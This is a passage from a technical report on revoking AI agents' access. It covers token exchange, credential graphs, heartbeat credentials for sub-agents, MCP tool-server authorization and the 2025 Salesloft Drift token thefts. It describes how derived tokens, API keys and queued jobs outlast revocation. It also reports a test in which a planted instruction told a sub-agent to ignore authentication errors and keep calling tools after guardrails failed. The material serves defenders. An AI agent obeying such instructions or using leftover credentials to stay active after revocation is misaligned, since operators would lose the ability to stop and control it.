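Microsoft has continued to extend CAE to more services. *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps* (Wong, 2025) announced support in Microsoft's software development service, and *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Power Platform followed in August 2026. But the latter article also concludes that CAE covers considerably less than Microsoft's account suggests.

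Most of the evidence from outside Microsoft comes from demonstrations. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) describes a test of eight implementations in October 2025. Okta, an identity provider, and SGNL, an access-management company, showed products that could send and receive notices. Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real time digital identity security signals* lists Thales among nine companies that showed implementations at a London conference earlier that year.

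| Service | Support for revocation notices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams | Refuse tokens after events affecting user accounts | ERNW |
| Microsoft Graph | Also covers applications that opt in, but not managed identities | Microsoft |
| Azure DevOps | Rollout to all customers due by mid-December 2025 | Wong |
| Power Platform | Added in August 2026 | Office 365 for IT Pros |
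| Azure Resource Manager, Key Vault, Storage, Intune | No sign of support in 2026 tests | ERNW |
| Okta, SGNL's CAEP Hub | Sent and received notices in the 2025 test | OpenID Foundation |
| Google, IBM, Jamf, Omnissa, SailPoint | Took part in the 2025 test | OpenID Foundation |
| Apple | Named as an adopter, without details of products | OpenID Foundation |

A successful demonstration does not mean that a customer can connect any two of these products. The OpenID Foundation is still drafting an interoperability profile, a common set of requirements for products that use CAEP. The working group decided on 15 September 2026 to revise the draft and restart its review, according to *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

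The invoice company would need an identity provider that sends notices and a purchasing system that acts on them. Microsoft's CAE could not supply this directly, because ERNW found no public interface that lets other companies' services join. With a working connection and a one-minute delay, the service account would close at 10:01 instead of 11:01.

The accounting key would keep working until 13:16 in either case. CAEP's standard list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys, although two parties can agree to add them. Even then, the company's identity provider would have nothing to report, because it has no record of this key.

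## Credentials that produce other credentials

The timings so far treat each credential separately, but an agent can often use one credential to obtain another, which may keep working after the security team revokes the first. An agent might exchange a token for a new one, read stored passwords, or create an account or key. If it holds a signing key, it can also produce valid tokens without contacting the identity provider. In each case, the team needs to know whether the new credential stops working when the old one does.

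### Token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how a program exchanges one token for another. The program sends the issuer a subject token, which represents the party the program acts for, and may add an actor token, which represents the program itself. The issuer checks them and returns a new token, often with fewer permissions or for a different service. In the standard's example, a web service receives a caller's token and exchanges it for one that is valid for a minute at a back-end service. An agent can get a token for a sub-agent in the same way.

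Exchanging a token leaves the original valid and "does not create a tight linkage" between the two tokens. An issuer may cancel the derived token when someone revokes the original, but Jones and colleagues leave this to each implementation. So even if a product supports token exchange, a security team can't assume that a sub-agent loses access when its parent does.

Exchange can also extend an agent's access. An issuer may limit the new token to the original's expiry time, but the standard doesn't require this. For example, an agent whose token expires at 10:40 could exchange it at 10:35 for a 60-minute token and keep access until 11:35. If the agent's account has been disabled, an issuer with access to that status should refuse the exchange. But an issuer at another company that checks only the original token's signature and expiry may still grant the new token.

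Issuers don't normally include a refresh token in a token exchange. The standard allows one when a program needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. This helps with overnight jobs but prolongs an incident. Issuers also decide whether a program must authenticate before an exchange. If they don't require this, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

A derived token can name the current actor and each earlier one in the delegation chain. Investigators can use this history, but the standard forbids services from considering the earlier actors when they decide on access. A service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a token just because a compromised agent appears earlier in the chain. The history may also be missing if the agent impersonates a user. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft, points out that existing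 specifications don't represent delegation relationships consistently across token formats.

### Stored secrets, new accounts and signing keys

A credential for a secrets store lets its holder read and copy every password and key it grants access to. Revoking the credential prevents further reads but doesn't affect copies the holder has already made. The team has to replace every secret the credential granted access to, unless a complete log shows that the holder read only some of them.

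An administrator's credential may let its holder create accounts or API keys. Each new account has its own password, and the directory may list it alongside hundreds of legitimate ones. Disabling the administrator's account usually leaves the new accounts working.

A stolen signing key can give even wider access. If services check tokens locally, anyone with a copy of the identity provider's private key can make a token for any account, with any permissions and expiry time. The identity provider has no log entry for this token because it didn't issue it, and disabling the account named in the token doesn't stop services from accepting it.

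The remedy is to replace the signing key and have every service stop trusting the old one. All tokens signed with the old key then fail, including legitimate ones, so every program has to obtain new tokens. The change may also take time to reach services. Help Net Security's *ZeroID*, an article on an open-source identity platform for agents, describes software that checks tokens against a cached list of public keys. A service that works this way may trust the old key until it refreshes the list. A forged reference token fails because it matches no record at the issuer.

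### A graph with two kinds of link

A team can draw these relationships as a graph. Each credential is a node, and a link runs from one credential to another if the holder of the first can obtain the second. A link is dependent if the derived credential stops working when its source does, and independent otherwise. Even if the link is independent, the derived credential may still expire on its own.

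The same kind of operation can produce either kind of link. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity system that revokes an agent's descendants and their API keys when someone deletes the agent, so those links are dependent. But holders of some tokens can narrow the permissions and pass the result on without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation down such a chain "largely unsolved", because the issuer has no immediate way to reach tokens that agents have passed on offline.

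Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for dependent links. Their graph has agents as nodes and delegations as links, starting from trusted parties called roots. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If reach(G) is the set of agents that the roots can reach in graph G, then withdrawing delegation e should remove the authority of

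T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G − e)

This is the set of agents that the roots could reach before the withdrawal but not after. The rule also works for a graph of credentials if each independent credential counts as an extra root, since such a credential stays valid without a path from anything else.

Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate work to one translation agent. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, the translation agent should keep working for the billing agent. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn link stops that work too, which Liu and colleagues call over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, is stopping only the agents in the system's own organisation and missing those further down the chain in another.

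An incident team that withdraws several delegations at once has to calculate their joint effect. Withdrawing both delegations leaves the translation agent with no parent, but withdrawing either one alone leaves it with one. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately and adds up the results would therefore cancel nothing. In tests on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

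Liu and colleagues also tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, an agent had more than one parent. On average, cancelling everything below a link removed too much for 47% of links, and stopping at the organisation's boundary removed too little for 62%. The researchers designed these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often either error happens in practice.

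The rule identifies which agents have lost authorisation, but an agent can be authorised and still untrustworthy. If the scheduling agent was compromised, it may have passed harmful instructions to the translation agent. Having another parent does not protect the translation agent from that. A team investigating a compromise therefore needs to identify everything the compromised credential could reach by either kind of link.

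### Listing what a credential can reach

A team can find this set with a short procedure:

1. Start a list with the compromised credential.
2. For each credential on the list, work out what its holder could exchange it for, read, create or sign, and add the results. Permissions show what was possible, and logs may show what the holder did.
3. Mark a link as dependent only if the issuer's documentation or a test confirms that the derived credential stops with its source. Mark every other link as independent.
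4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a complete pass adds nothing.
5. Cancel the compromised credential, then make another pass to catch anything its holder created in the meantime. Cancel or replace each independent credential separately.

Liu and colleagues computed the effect of a withdrawal in a graph of 2,000 agents in about two milliseconds. Most of the work is finding the links, which may be recorded in several companies' systems or not at all.

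Suppose the invoice agent exchanged its 09:40 token at 09:50 for two 60-minute tokens for its sub-agents. One sub-agent uses its token at a text-recognition service to extract figures from scanned pages. That service checks every token with the identity provider, which the company has configured to cancel exchanged tokens when someone disables the original account.

The other sub-agent checks suppliers' details at services that verify tokens locally. At 09:52 it uses its token to create an API key at one of them, a credit-reference service. At 10:00 the security team disables the agent's service account.

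| Credential | Source | Link from its source | Works until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent's access token | Login with the service account at 09:40 | Independent | 10:40 |
| Text-extraction sub-agent's token | Exchange at 09:50 | Dependent | 10:00 |
| Supplier-checking sub-agent's token | Exchange at 09:50 | Independent | 10:50 |
| API key at the credit-reference service | Created with the supplier-checking token at 09:52 | Independent | Someone deletes it |

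The team can find the two exchanged tokens through the identity provider's log, but not the API key. To find the key, they have to identify which services accept the supplier-checking token and check each service's list of keys. If they revoked only the token, the sub-agent could still use the key.

Work started with a credential can also continue without it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that places a message in a queue and reserves something at an outside service. The operator then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit, but another worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

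In tests by Zhu and Wang of the company Accentrust, a scheduled action still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in the one that only retired its authority. The action failed when the receiving service also blocked anything that relied on the retired authority. Their protocol reports an "indeterminate" result when evidence is missing, so a service's failure to respond doesn't count as proof that work has stopped.

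### Heartbeats for sub-agents

An agent may start dozens of sub-agents, and a team can't easily trace each one's credentials during an incident. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, preprint, May 2026) proposes making sub-agents' credentials depend on their parent. The aim is to stop "zombie agents", which are sub-agents that can still authenticate after the operator has revoked their parent.

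The parent has a private key for signing short messages called heartbeats. Time is divided into numbered intervals of Δh seconds, and in each interval the parent signs the interval's number and sends the signed message to its sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own private key and a credential that contains a hash of its parent's public key.

When a sub-agent calls a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat and returns both signatures with its credential. The service then makes four checks:

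1. The heartbeat is no older than the permitted age, W_max.
2. The parent's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The credential belongs to a sub-agent of that parent.
4. The sub-agent's own signature on the challenge is valid.

The service needs only a stored copy of the parent's public key and a clock. The operator can revoke the sub-agents without sending a stop message to them or the service, by stopping the parent from sending heartbeats. The sub-agents then lose access when their last heartbeat becomes too old.

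The time this takes has an upper bound. Suppose the operator stops the parent at time t_r. The last heartbeat then has the interval number e_r = ⌊t_r / Δh⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. A service whose clock reads t_v accepts this heartbeat as long as

⌊t_v / Δh⌋ − e_r ≤ W_max / Δh

Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds, and the 40-second figure uses a maximum age of 30. The service then accepts the heartbeat in interval e_r and the next three, and rejects it once its clock reaches 10 × (e_r + 4) seconds. Because interval e_r began no later than t_r, that moment comes at most 40 seconds after t_r. If the service's clock runs up to ε seconds slow, the wait can be that much longer. The zombie window W_z, the time for which a sub-agent can still authenticate, is therefore

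W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

If the clocks agree to within a second, the limit is 41 seconds. The exact wait depends on when in the interval the operator stops the parent. If an interval begins at 10:00:00, the wait is 40 seconds when the parent is stopped at that moment and 31 seconds when it is stopped at 10:00:09.

### What the experiments found

Deochake tested the protocol in a sandbox with five sub-agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the sub-agents made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds after their parent stopped, and the tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none.

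Together, the sub-agents made about four calls a second in both runs, so the benefit came entirely from the earlier cut-off. At that rate, one-hour tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls. But the heartbeat test used a 20-second limit. The recommended settings allow 40 seconds, enough for the same five sub-agents to make about 160 calls, which is a lot if each call changes a supplier's bank details.

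In another test, a planted instruction told a sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and keep calling its tools. Guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, failed to stop it, and the sub-agent made 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the sub-agent still tried to continue, but all 10 of its attempts failed. This result, like the paper's claim of "zero post-revocation tool calls", covers only calls made after the heartbeat had expired. The test supports putting the check outside the agent, but a service that rechecked ordinary tokens with their issuer would also have refused the calls.

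The largest live hierarchy had 49 agents on four levels. After Deochake stopped the agent at the top, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. In a smaller test with three levels, a sub-agent at the bottom lost access after 8.16 seconds, which Deochake counts as a pass even though the stated limit was 8.

The paper is unclear about how a revocation passes down several levels. Its verification procedure checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat, so a sub-agent could continue as long as its own parent kept signing heartbeats. Elsewhere, Deochake states that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which suggests that services check every ancestor. A company would need services to do this, because otherwise the revocation depends on each intermediate agent to stop sending heartbeats.

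Lost heartbeats can also cut off legitimate sub-agents. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals and found that services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, and 1.24% when it lost 30%. A sub-agent's last heartbeat becomes too old only after it misses four in a row, which should happen 0.01% of the time at 10% loss. The higher simulated rate is about what one would expect if the sub-agents started with no heartbeat, so services might wrongly refuse long-running ones less often.

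Lowering the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 would cut the zombie window to 20 seconds, but it raised wrongful refusals at 10% loss from 0.15% to 1.11%. These figures assume each loss is independent. In a real outage, a network may lose every heartbeat at once, which would stop all the sub-agents within about 40 seconds.

A parent can prepare for an outage by giving its sub-agents heartbeats for future intervals. The sub-agents can then keep working without contact with the parent, but they can also keep working after the operator stops it, until the stored heartbeats run out or services replace the parent's public key.

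### How far the claims hold

The paper's main result is a 90-fold reduction in the zombie window, from 3,600 seconds to 40. The 3,600-second figure assumes one-hour tokens that services check only locally, an option that Help Net Security also reports for ZeroID. Compared with the five-minute certificates that Deochake also considers, the reduction is only 7.5-fold. Checking each token with its issuer can also be faster than waiting for a heartbeat to expire.

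The advantage of heartbeats is clearest when a service can't reach the issuer. Deochake argues that ordinary token checks then fail open, meaning the service accepts tokens it can't verify, although a company can configure its services to refuse them. Heartbeats let the service keep accepting healthy sub-agents during the outage, as long as the parent's messages still reach them.

Deochake also claims that heartbeats cut the time a thief can use a stolen sub-agent key 295-fold. But the thief lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation, compared with 3,600 seconds under OAuth, which is a 273-fold reduction. In both cases the thief can act freely until the operator notices, and Deochake acknowledges that this time comes on top of the zombie window.

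A stolen parent key is more serious because the thief can sign new heartbeats after the operator has stopped the parent. Services accept these heartbeats until they receive a replacement public key, which requires the kind of network update the protocol otherwise avoids. The proof of the time limit therefore assumes that the parent's key stays in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that signs messages without releasing the key. If the parent is the compromised agent, the operator must also be able to stop the signing from outside the agent's program.

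Cutting off one sub-agent is less reliable than stopping them all. The parent cuts off a sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats, but the signed heartbeats aren't specific to their recipients, so the excluded sub-agent can use a copy passed on by another. A team that wants to exclude a single compromised sub-agent should therefore also revoke that sub-agent's own credential.

Deochake works at a security vendor and ran the benchmarks on a single workstation with simulated network conditions. The choice of model has little effect on whether a signature check works, but it matters more for whether an agent looks for another route. The tests could not show whether an agent would do so, because a wrapper applied the check to every tool call. In the invoice company, the supplier-checking sub-agent's token could stop working by 10:00:40 if the services it used required heartbeats. The API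 key would still work at the credit-reference service unless that service also required heartbeats.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the experiments by October 2026. Zhu and Wang cite heartbeat credentials as a way to limit how long an agent's authority lasts, but did not repeat the experiments.

### Other ways to revoke sub-agents

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes several alternatives. One is to use tokens that expire after five minutes. Another is for the service to check a token's parent and every earlier token in the chain. Cancelling any token then disables all those below it, but each check takes longer as the chain grows. A third is a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value that represents all valid tokens. When the issuer removes a token from the accumulator, the service's check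 on that token fails.

| Method | How a sub-agent loses access | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | The issuer refuses to renew its token | Access can last five more minutes, and the issuer handles more requests |
| Checking the chain | The service finds a revoked ancestor | Checks slow down as the chain grows |
| Accumulator | The issuer removes a token from the set of valid ones | Services need an up-to-date value |
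| Revocation notices | The issuer notifies each service | Both sides must support the notices |
| Heartbeats | Its last heartbeat becomes too old | Network failures can stop healthy agents |

Agents that copy or modify themselves need further controls. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers an agent with permission to spend 100 units that creates two successors. If each receives a copy of the permission, together they can spend 200. The paper's protocol divides the original amount between the successors and keeps a record of each one's ancestors. When the operator revokes an ancestor, services refuse its descendants at their next request, even if they were offline when the ancestor was revoked. This works only if every request that matters passes through the system that keeps the record.

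All of these methods take effect only after someone revokes something. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) addresses the period before that, when a sub-agent's credential is still valid but an agent higher in the chain has become suspect. It proposes a rule under which a service would consider the higher agent's state. The invoice agent was suspect from the accountant's alarm at 09:45 until the team disabled its account at 10:00, and it obtained both sub-agents' tokens in that time.

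## Tool servers and outside services that hold their own credentials

An agent can also act through a credential it never holds. The invoice agent looks up suppliers through a tool server (path 4), which logs in to the supplier database with its own password. Disabling the agent's service account leaves that password valid, so the agent can still reach the database as long as the tool server answers its requests.

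### One lookup, two credentials

Suppose the agent needs a supplier's bank details. At 09:40 its program obtained a 60-minute access token for the tool server from the identity provider. The lookup takes four steps:

1. The model writes a request for the supplier's record, and the agent's program sends it to the tool server with the access token.
2. The tool server checks the token's signature, expiry time and audience. The audience is the service for which the identity provider issued the token.
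3. The tool server logs in to the database with its own account name and password. The database checks the password and that account's permissions.
4. The database returns the record to the tool server, which sends it on to the agent.

Only step 2 depends on the identity provider. The database never receives the agent's token, and its log records every query under the tool server's account, whichever agent made the request.

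When the team disables the service account at 10:00, the effect on this path depends on how the tool server checks its callers. It may not check them at all, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Some tool servers run on the same host as the agent and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. Under the specification, these servers should take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings that the host passes to a program, instead of using the specification's OAuth procedure.

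| How the tool server treats its callers | Effect of disabling the service account at 10:00 |
|---|---|
| Checks each token with the identity provider | The next call fails |
| Checks tokens locally | Calls work until 10:40 |
| Runs on another machine and asks for no token | None |
| Runs on the agent's host and asks for no token | None |

The database password stays valid in all four cases. If the tool server runs on the agent's host, an agent that can run commands there may also be able to read the server's settings. If those settings include the password, stopping the tool server no longer cuts the agent off from the database.

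### What the MCP specification requires

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorization in it and describes them as clarifications of established OAuth practice. The rules on audience and forwarding apply to tool servers that use MCP's authorization:

- When an agent's program requests a token, it must name the tool server that it wants to use.
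- The tool server must reject any token that the issuer did not intend for it.
- If the tool server calls another service that uses OAuth, it needs a separate token from that service's issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to forward the agent's token.

Forwarding callers' tokens to other services would let callers get around limits and monitoring that depend on a token's audience. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that it confuses investigators, because the receiving service's log may attribute the tool server's requests to another identity. Someone who stole a token could also extract data through the tool server.

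The ban on forwarding tokens adds work during an incident. If a tool server forwarded the agent's token, cancelling that token could block both steps of the call, provided that both services checked for revocation. With separate tokens, the team must also cancel the second token or make the tool server refuse the agent. The ban still seems worth the extra work because a stolen token works at only one service. Tabata notes that an application's credentials are also bound to the issuer they came from, so an agent registered with three issuers has three registrations to cancel.

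The specification leaves many decisions that affect revocation to whoever builds the system. It recommends short-lived access tokens without giving a number, and its security considerations contain no revocation rule. It also treats the issuer's inner workings as out of scope, and the issuer decides whether to provide refresh tokens. One compliant tool server may therefore refuse a disabled agent at once while another accepts it for an hour. The audience rules don't cover the supplier database's password, because it isn't an OAuth token. Otsuka and colleagues rate MCP as only a partial answer to agents' identity needs because it leaves identity out of scope by design.

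An agent's token can also gain permissions during a long task. When a tool server refuses a request for lack of permission, the agent's program can ask for a new token. Under the specification, it should request all the permissions it asked for before, plus the missing one, so that earlier work doesn't fail. An agent that starts with permission to read supplier records may later have a token that also lets it change them.

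### When a server acts for the wrong caller

A token with the right audience proves that the agent may call the tool server, but not that it may make a particular query. The database can't check this either, because every query arrives under the tool server's account. If the tool server doesn't check the agent's permissions, it becomes a confused deputy, like the procurement agent that an attacker talked into approving payments. In an example from FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization*, Alice may read only her own files, but she calls a server whose service account can read every file in the organisation. Unless the server enforces Alice's limits, she can read all of those files.

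The invoice company could easily have the same problem. Suppose the purchasing department uses the same tool server to update suppliers' records, so the server's database account has permission to change them. The invoice agent is only supposed to read them. If the tool server offers the same functions to every caller with a valid token, the invoice agent can change a supplier's bank details, which might explain what the accountant noticed.

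Disabling one caller on a server like this may not stop a compromised agent. If the invoice agent can still message another agent that the server accepts, it may get that agent to make the same query. The team therefore has to find out which other agents use the server and whether the invoice agent can contact them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation also describes a form of this problem that involves user consent. A tool server may connect many agents to one outside service, such as a calendar provider, and register there as a single application. After a user approves that application once, the provider may not ask again when a different agent sends a request through the same server. MCP therefore requires such a server to keep its own record of which agents' programs each user has approved, and to check that record before contacting the provider.

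The provider lists only the tool server, so removing that entry cuts off every agent that uses the server. To cut off just one agent, a team has to block it at the tool server.

### The invoice agent's mailbox and database

The mail provider issues the tokens for the agent's mailbox (path 2) and has no link to the company's identity provider, so it receives no signal when the team disables the service account at 10:00. The agent can keep renewing its access until someone removes the grant at the mail provider, and its last access token may work for a short time after that.

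For the supplier database, the right step depends on the kind of compromise. If the agent followed a planted instruction or exceeded its task, changing the database password stops the tool server for only a few minutes. Once an administrator gives the tool server the new password, the agent's requests succeed again. To stop them, the team has to make the tool server refuse the agent or shut the tool server down.

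If an intruder has read the database password from the tool server's file, blocking the agent at the tool server won't stop the intruder, who can log in to the database directly. The team has to change the password in the database. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so the team should also close any open connections.

At 10:01 the team doesn't know which of these happened. The safe course is to stop the tool server, change the password and close the open connections, although this also stops the purchasing department's work.

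### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Attackers used outside credentials of this kind on a large scale in August 2025. Salesloft, which makes sales software, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens for that company's data, and Drift stored the tokens in its own cloud environment.

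According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the intruder used the tokens to export data from Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesforce accepted the tokens as Drift's, so the intruder didn't need to trick the chat agent or break into Salesforce.

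Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". Later accounts often give this count of possible victims as the number of organisations breached. Two affected customers, Cloudflare (2025) and Palo Alto Networks (*Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response*, 2025), refer to hundreds of organisations.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. According to Salesloft's first notice, it had detected the problem that day, so the revocation was quick, but the intruder had been exporting data for up to twelve days by then. Cloudflare's logs show that the intruder first logged in on 12 August and ran the main export on 17 August in just over three minutes. Shorter-lived access tokens might not have helped much, because the intruder also had refresh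 tokens. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, a series by an employee of the identity provider Okta, adds that many of the stolen tokens were months old and still valid.

The revocation of 20 August also covered too little. Salesloft said at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Also on 28 August, Salesforce announced that it had disabled its connections with all Salesloft products, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. It later restored all of them except Drift (Salesforce, 2025).

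Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft could not cancel these keys and told each customer to revoke them at the service that had issued them.

| Credential | Who could cancel it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce | 20 August |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google | About 28 August |
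| API keys that customers had given to Drift | Each customer, at each service | No common date |
| Cloudflare API tokens in exported support cases | Cloudflare | 26 to 29 August |
| Other companies' secrets in exported support cases | Whoever issued or managed each one | No common date |

The last two rows concern secrets unrelated to Drift. People paste passwords and keys into support cases, and the intruder exported the text of those cases. Larsen and colleagues judge that harvesting credentials was the main aim, since the intruder searched the exported data for cloud access keys, passwords and database tokens. A cloud key found this way works until its owner replaces it, even if the Drift token that exposed it has been revoked. Customers therefore had to search their Salesforce records and replace every secret they found.

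The work of replacing credentials extended to Cloudflare and its customers. Salesloft and Salesforce told Cloudflare on 23 August that the theft affected it, three days after they had revoked the tokens. Cloudflare disabled the Drift account in its Salesforce system, replaced the credentials for its other outside services and searched the stolen text. It found 104 of its own API tokens there and replaced them between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the main export. It found no suspicious activity linked to them. On 2 September it told its customers to replace any other credentials they had put in a support case, because other companies had issued those credentials and Cloudflare could not replace them itself.

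Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the theft affected it but investigated because it used Drift. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but one email account was exposed through Drift Email. A company with a mailbox grant like the invoice agent's might also need to investigate without being notified, because neither its identity provider nor its own login records would show that a token had been stolen from an outside vendor.

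Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Salesforce has since used the same kind of cut-off. Salesforce (2026) reports that it disabled the connection to another outside application, Klue Battlecards, on 17 June 2026 to protect its customers. A platform can disconnect an application for all its customers at once, but only from its own service.

### Passing on a revocation

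When one company revokes an agent's access, the other companies that the agent uses usually don't find out. In a later post, Kolhe blames the lack of coordination in the Drift incident on the absence of a standard protocol for notifying the connected companies. That was close to true in August 2025, but the OpenID Foundation finalized its standards for revocation notices that September. The remaining problem is mostly adoption, since few services accept notices from unrelated companies.

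The company receiving a notice also has to trust it, because acting on it stops an agent that may be doing useful work, and a mistaken or forged notice would cause an outage. The two sides have to agree beforehand on who may send notices and which accounts each notice can affect. A vendor like Salesloft would have to agree on this with every service its customers connect.

A notice also helps only after someone has detected the problem. In the Drift case, a perfect notice system would not have prevented the exports of 8 to 18 August, because Salesloft did not detect them until 20 August. It might have let Cloudflare start searching for exposed secrets three days sooner. It could have stopped the Drift Email tokens about eight days sooner, but only if Salesloft had known on 20 August that they were at risk.

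Kolhe also points to an IETF draft on identity chaining, which covers an agent that has an identity at one company and needs access at another. The agent's program asks its own company's issuer for a signed statement addressed to the other company's issuer. The second issuer checks the statement and returns an access token for that company's services. The second company then knows which company vouches for the agent, and the agent needs no permanent account or API key there.

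The draft does not provide a way for the first company to pass on a revocation to the second. The second company issues its own token, which its services will accept even after the first company disables the agent. Short lifetimes for the signed statement and the token can limit how long the agent keeps this access. Suppose the statement lasts five minutes, the token lasts ten, and the second company issues no refresh tokens. If the first company disables the agent at 10:00, it will refuse to issue the agent another statement, but the agent could present its last one just before 10:05 and use the resulting token until almost 10:15.

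Both issuers have to support the procedure, and it does not help with existing grants and API keys. Longer chains are even harder, because a third company would have to judge a delegation that began two steps away.

### Credential brokers

A company can't make every outside service accept its revocation notices, but it can avoid giving the agent those services' credentials. It can use a credential broker, a service that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. The title of Berzinski (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents need access, not secrets*, summarizes the idea.

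The accounting service's API key (path 3) shows how it works. An administrator stores the key in the broker and gives the agent a handle, a random string that refers to the key but means nothing to the accounting service. When the agent wants to enter an invoice, the following happens:

1. The agent's program sends the request to the broker with the handle and proof of its own identity.
2. The broker checks that this agent owns the handle and may take this action.
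3. The broker adds the real key and sends the request to the accounting service.
4. The broker removes any secrets from the reply and returns it to the agent.

If the team cancels the handle at 10:00, the agent's next request fails. The accounting service still accepts the key, but the team may not need to replace it because the agent never had it. Other programs that use the same key have their own handles and keep working. The broker also lists every handle the agent has, which shortens the search that delayed the team earlier. Finding the handle takes five minutes, deciding takes ten, and the change takes effect in one, so the agent loses access at 10:01 instead of 13:16.

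The second step matters because a handle can leak as easily as a key. MCP's guidance has a similar rule for the identifiers that tool servers use to track unfinished work, such as a shopping cart. The server must not treat possession of the identifier as authentication, and it should tie the identifier to an authenticated user. If a broker accepted a handle from anyone, the handle would be another bearer credential, although the company could at least cancel it centrally.

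Cancelling the handle is not always enough. If the API key was in the agent's configuration file before the company installed the broker, someone may have copied it, so the company should replace the key when moving it to the broker. The agent might also have used the broker to create a new key at the accounting service. If the broker returned that key in a reply, the agent can keep using it after the handle is cancelled. The broker can prevent this by blocking requests that create credentials or by removing the new secret from the reply. Some brokers keep the refresh token but give the agent a short-lived access token, which may keep working until it expires.

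Until the team cancels its handle, a compromised agent can still request anything the broker allows, and the broker will carry out the request with a genuine key. This is the confused deputy problem again, so the broker needs rules for particular actions. For example, it could let the invoice agent enter invoices but refuse any change to a supplier's bank details.

Critics object that a broker concentrates access. An intruder who takes it over can use every credential in it, and an outage stops every agent that relies on it. The Drift thefts support this objection, since one intrusion exposed all the tokens that an outside vendor held for hundreds of companies. A broker that a company runs itself holds only that company's credentials, so the damage would be smaller, but an intruder could still reach the company's mail, accounts and databases at once. The company has to protect the broker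 at least as well as its identity provider and keep a way to cancel the underlying credentials if the broker is compromised.

A broker also fails if an agent can bypass it, for example by using a forgotten copy of the accounting key to call the accounting service directly. The service can guard against this by accepting the key only from the broker's network address. Cloudflare recommends address restrictions for connections between companies, and Salesloft published the addresses that Drift's traffic should come from so that customers could spot logins from elsewhere. An address restriction might have blocked the intruder's logins to Cloudflare's Salesforce system, which came from other addresses. It would not stop someone who sends requests from inside the permitted system.

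The invoice company could put the credentials for its first four paths behind a broker and cancel them together. The cloud role and the file store would remain open, because the agent's host can use both without going through the broker.

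## Network routes, running processes and stored instructions

A broker leaves two paths open, the cloud role and the file store, and both come from the invoice agent's host. Open database connections, queued jobs and planted instructions may also remain after credentials are replaced.

### Access that comes from a network location

The file store (path 6) has no login. A firewall rule admits the agent's host, so disabling the service account at 10:00 does not cut off the host's access. The rule has no key to replace and, unlike a token, no expiry date.

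Some services grant access based on where a connection comes from. Some accept connections from network addresses on an allowlist, and others accept any machine on the company's private network. Some programs accept requests only from the machine they run on, and trust every other program there.

Rules that allow access by network address often admit more machines than intended. Many companies send all their outgoing traffic through one shared address, so an outside service that allows this address admits every machine behind it. A rule may also cover a range of addresses. If the file store accepts every address in the server network, a sub-agent on another host can still reach it after the team blocks the first host. Even a rule for a single address can outlast the host, because the next machine to receive that address gets the same access.

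An address check is a useful addition to a key, but on its own it admits any program on the approved machine, including one an intruder installed.

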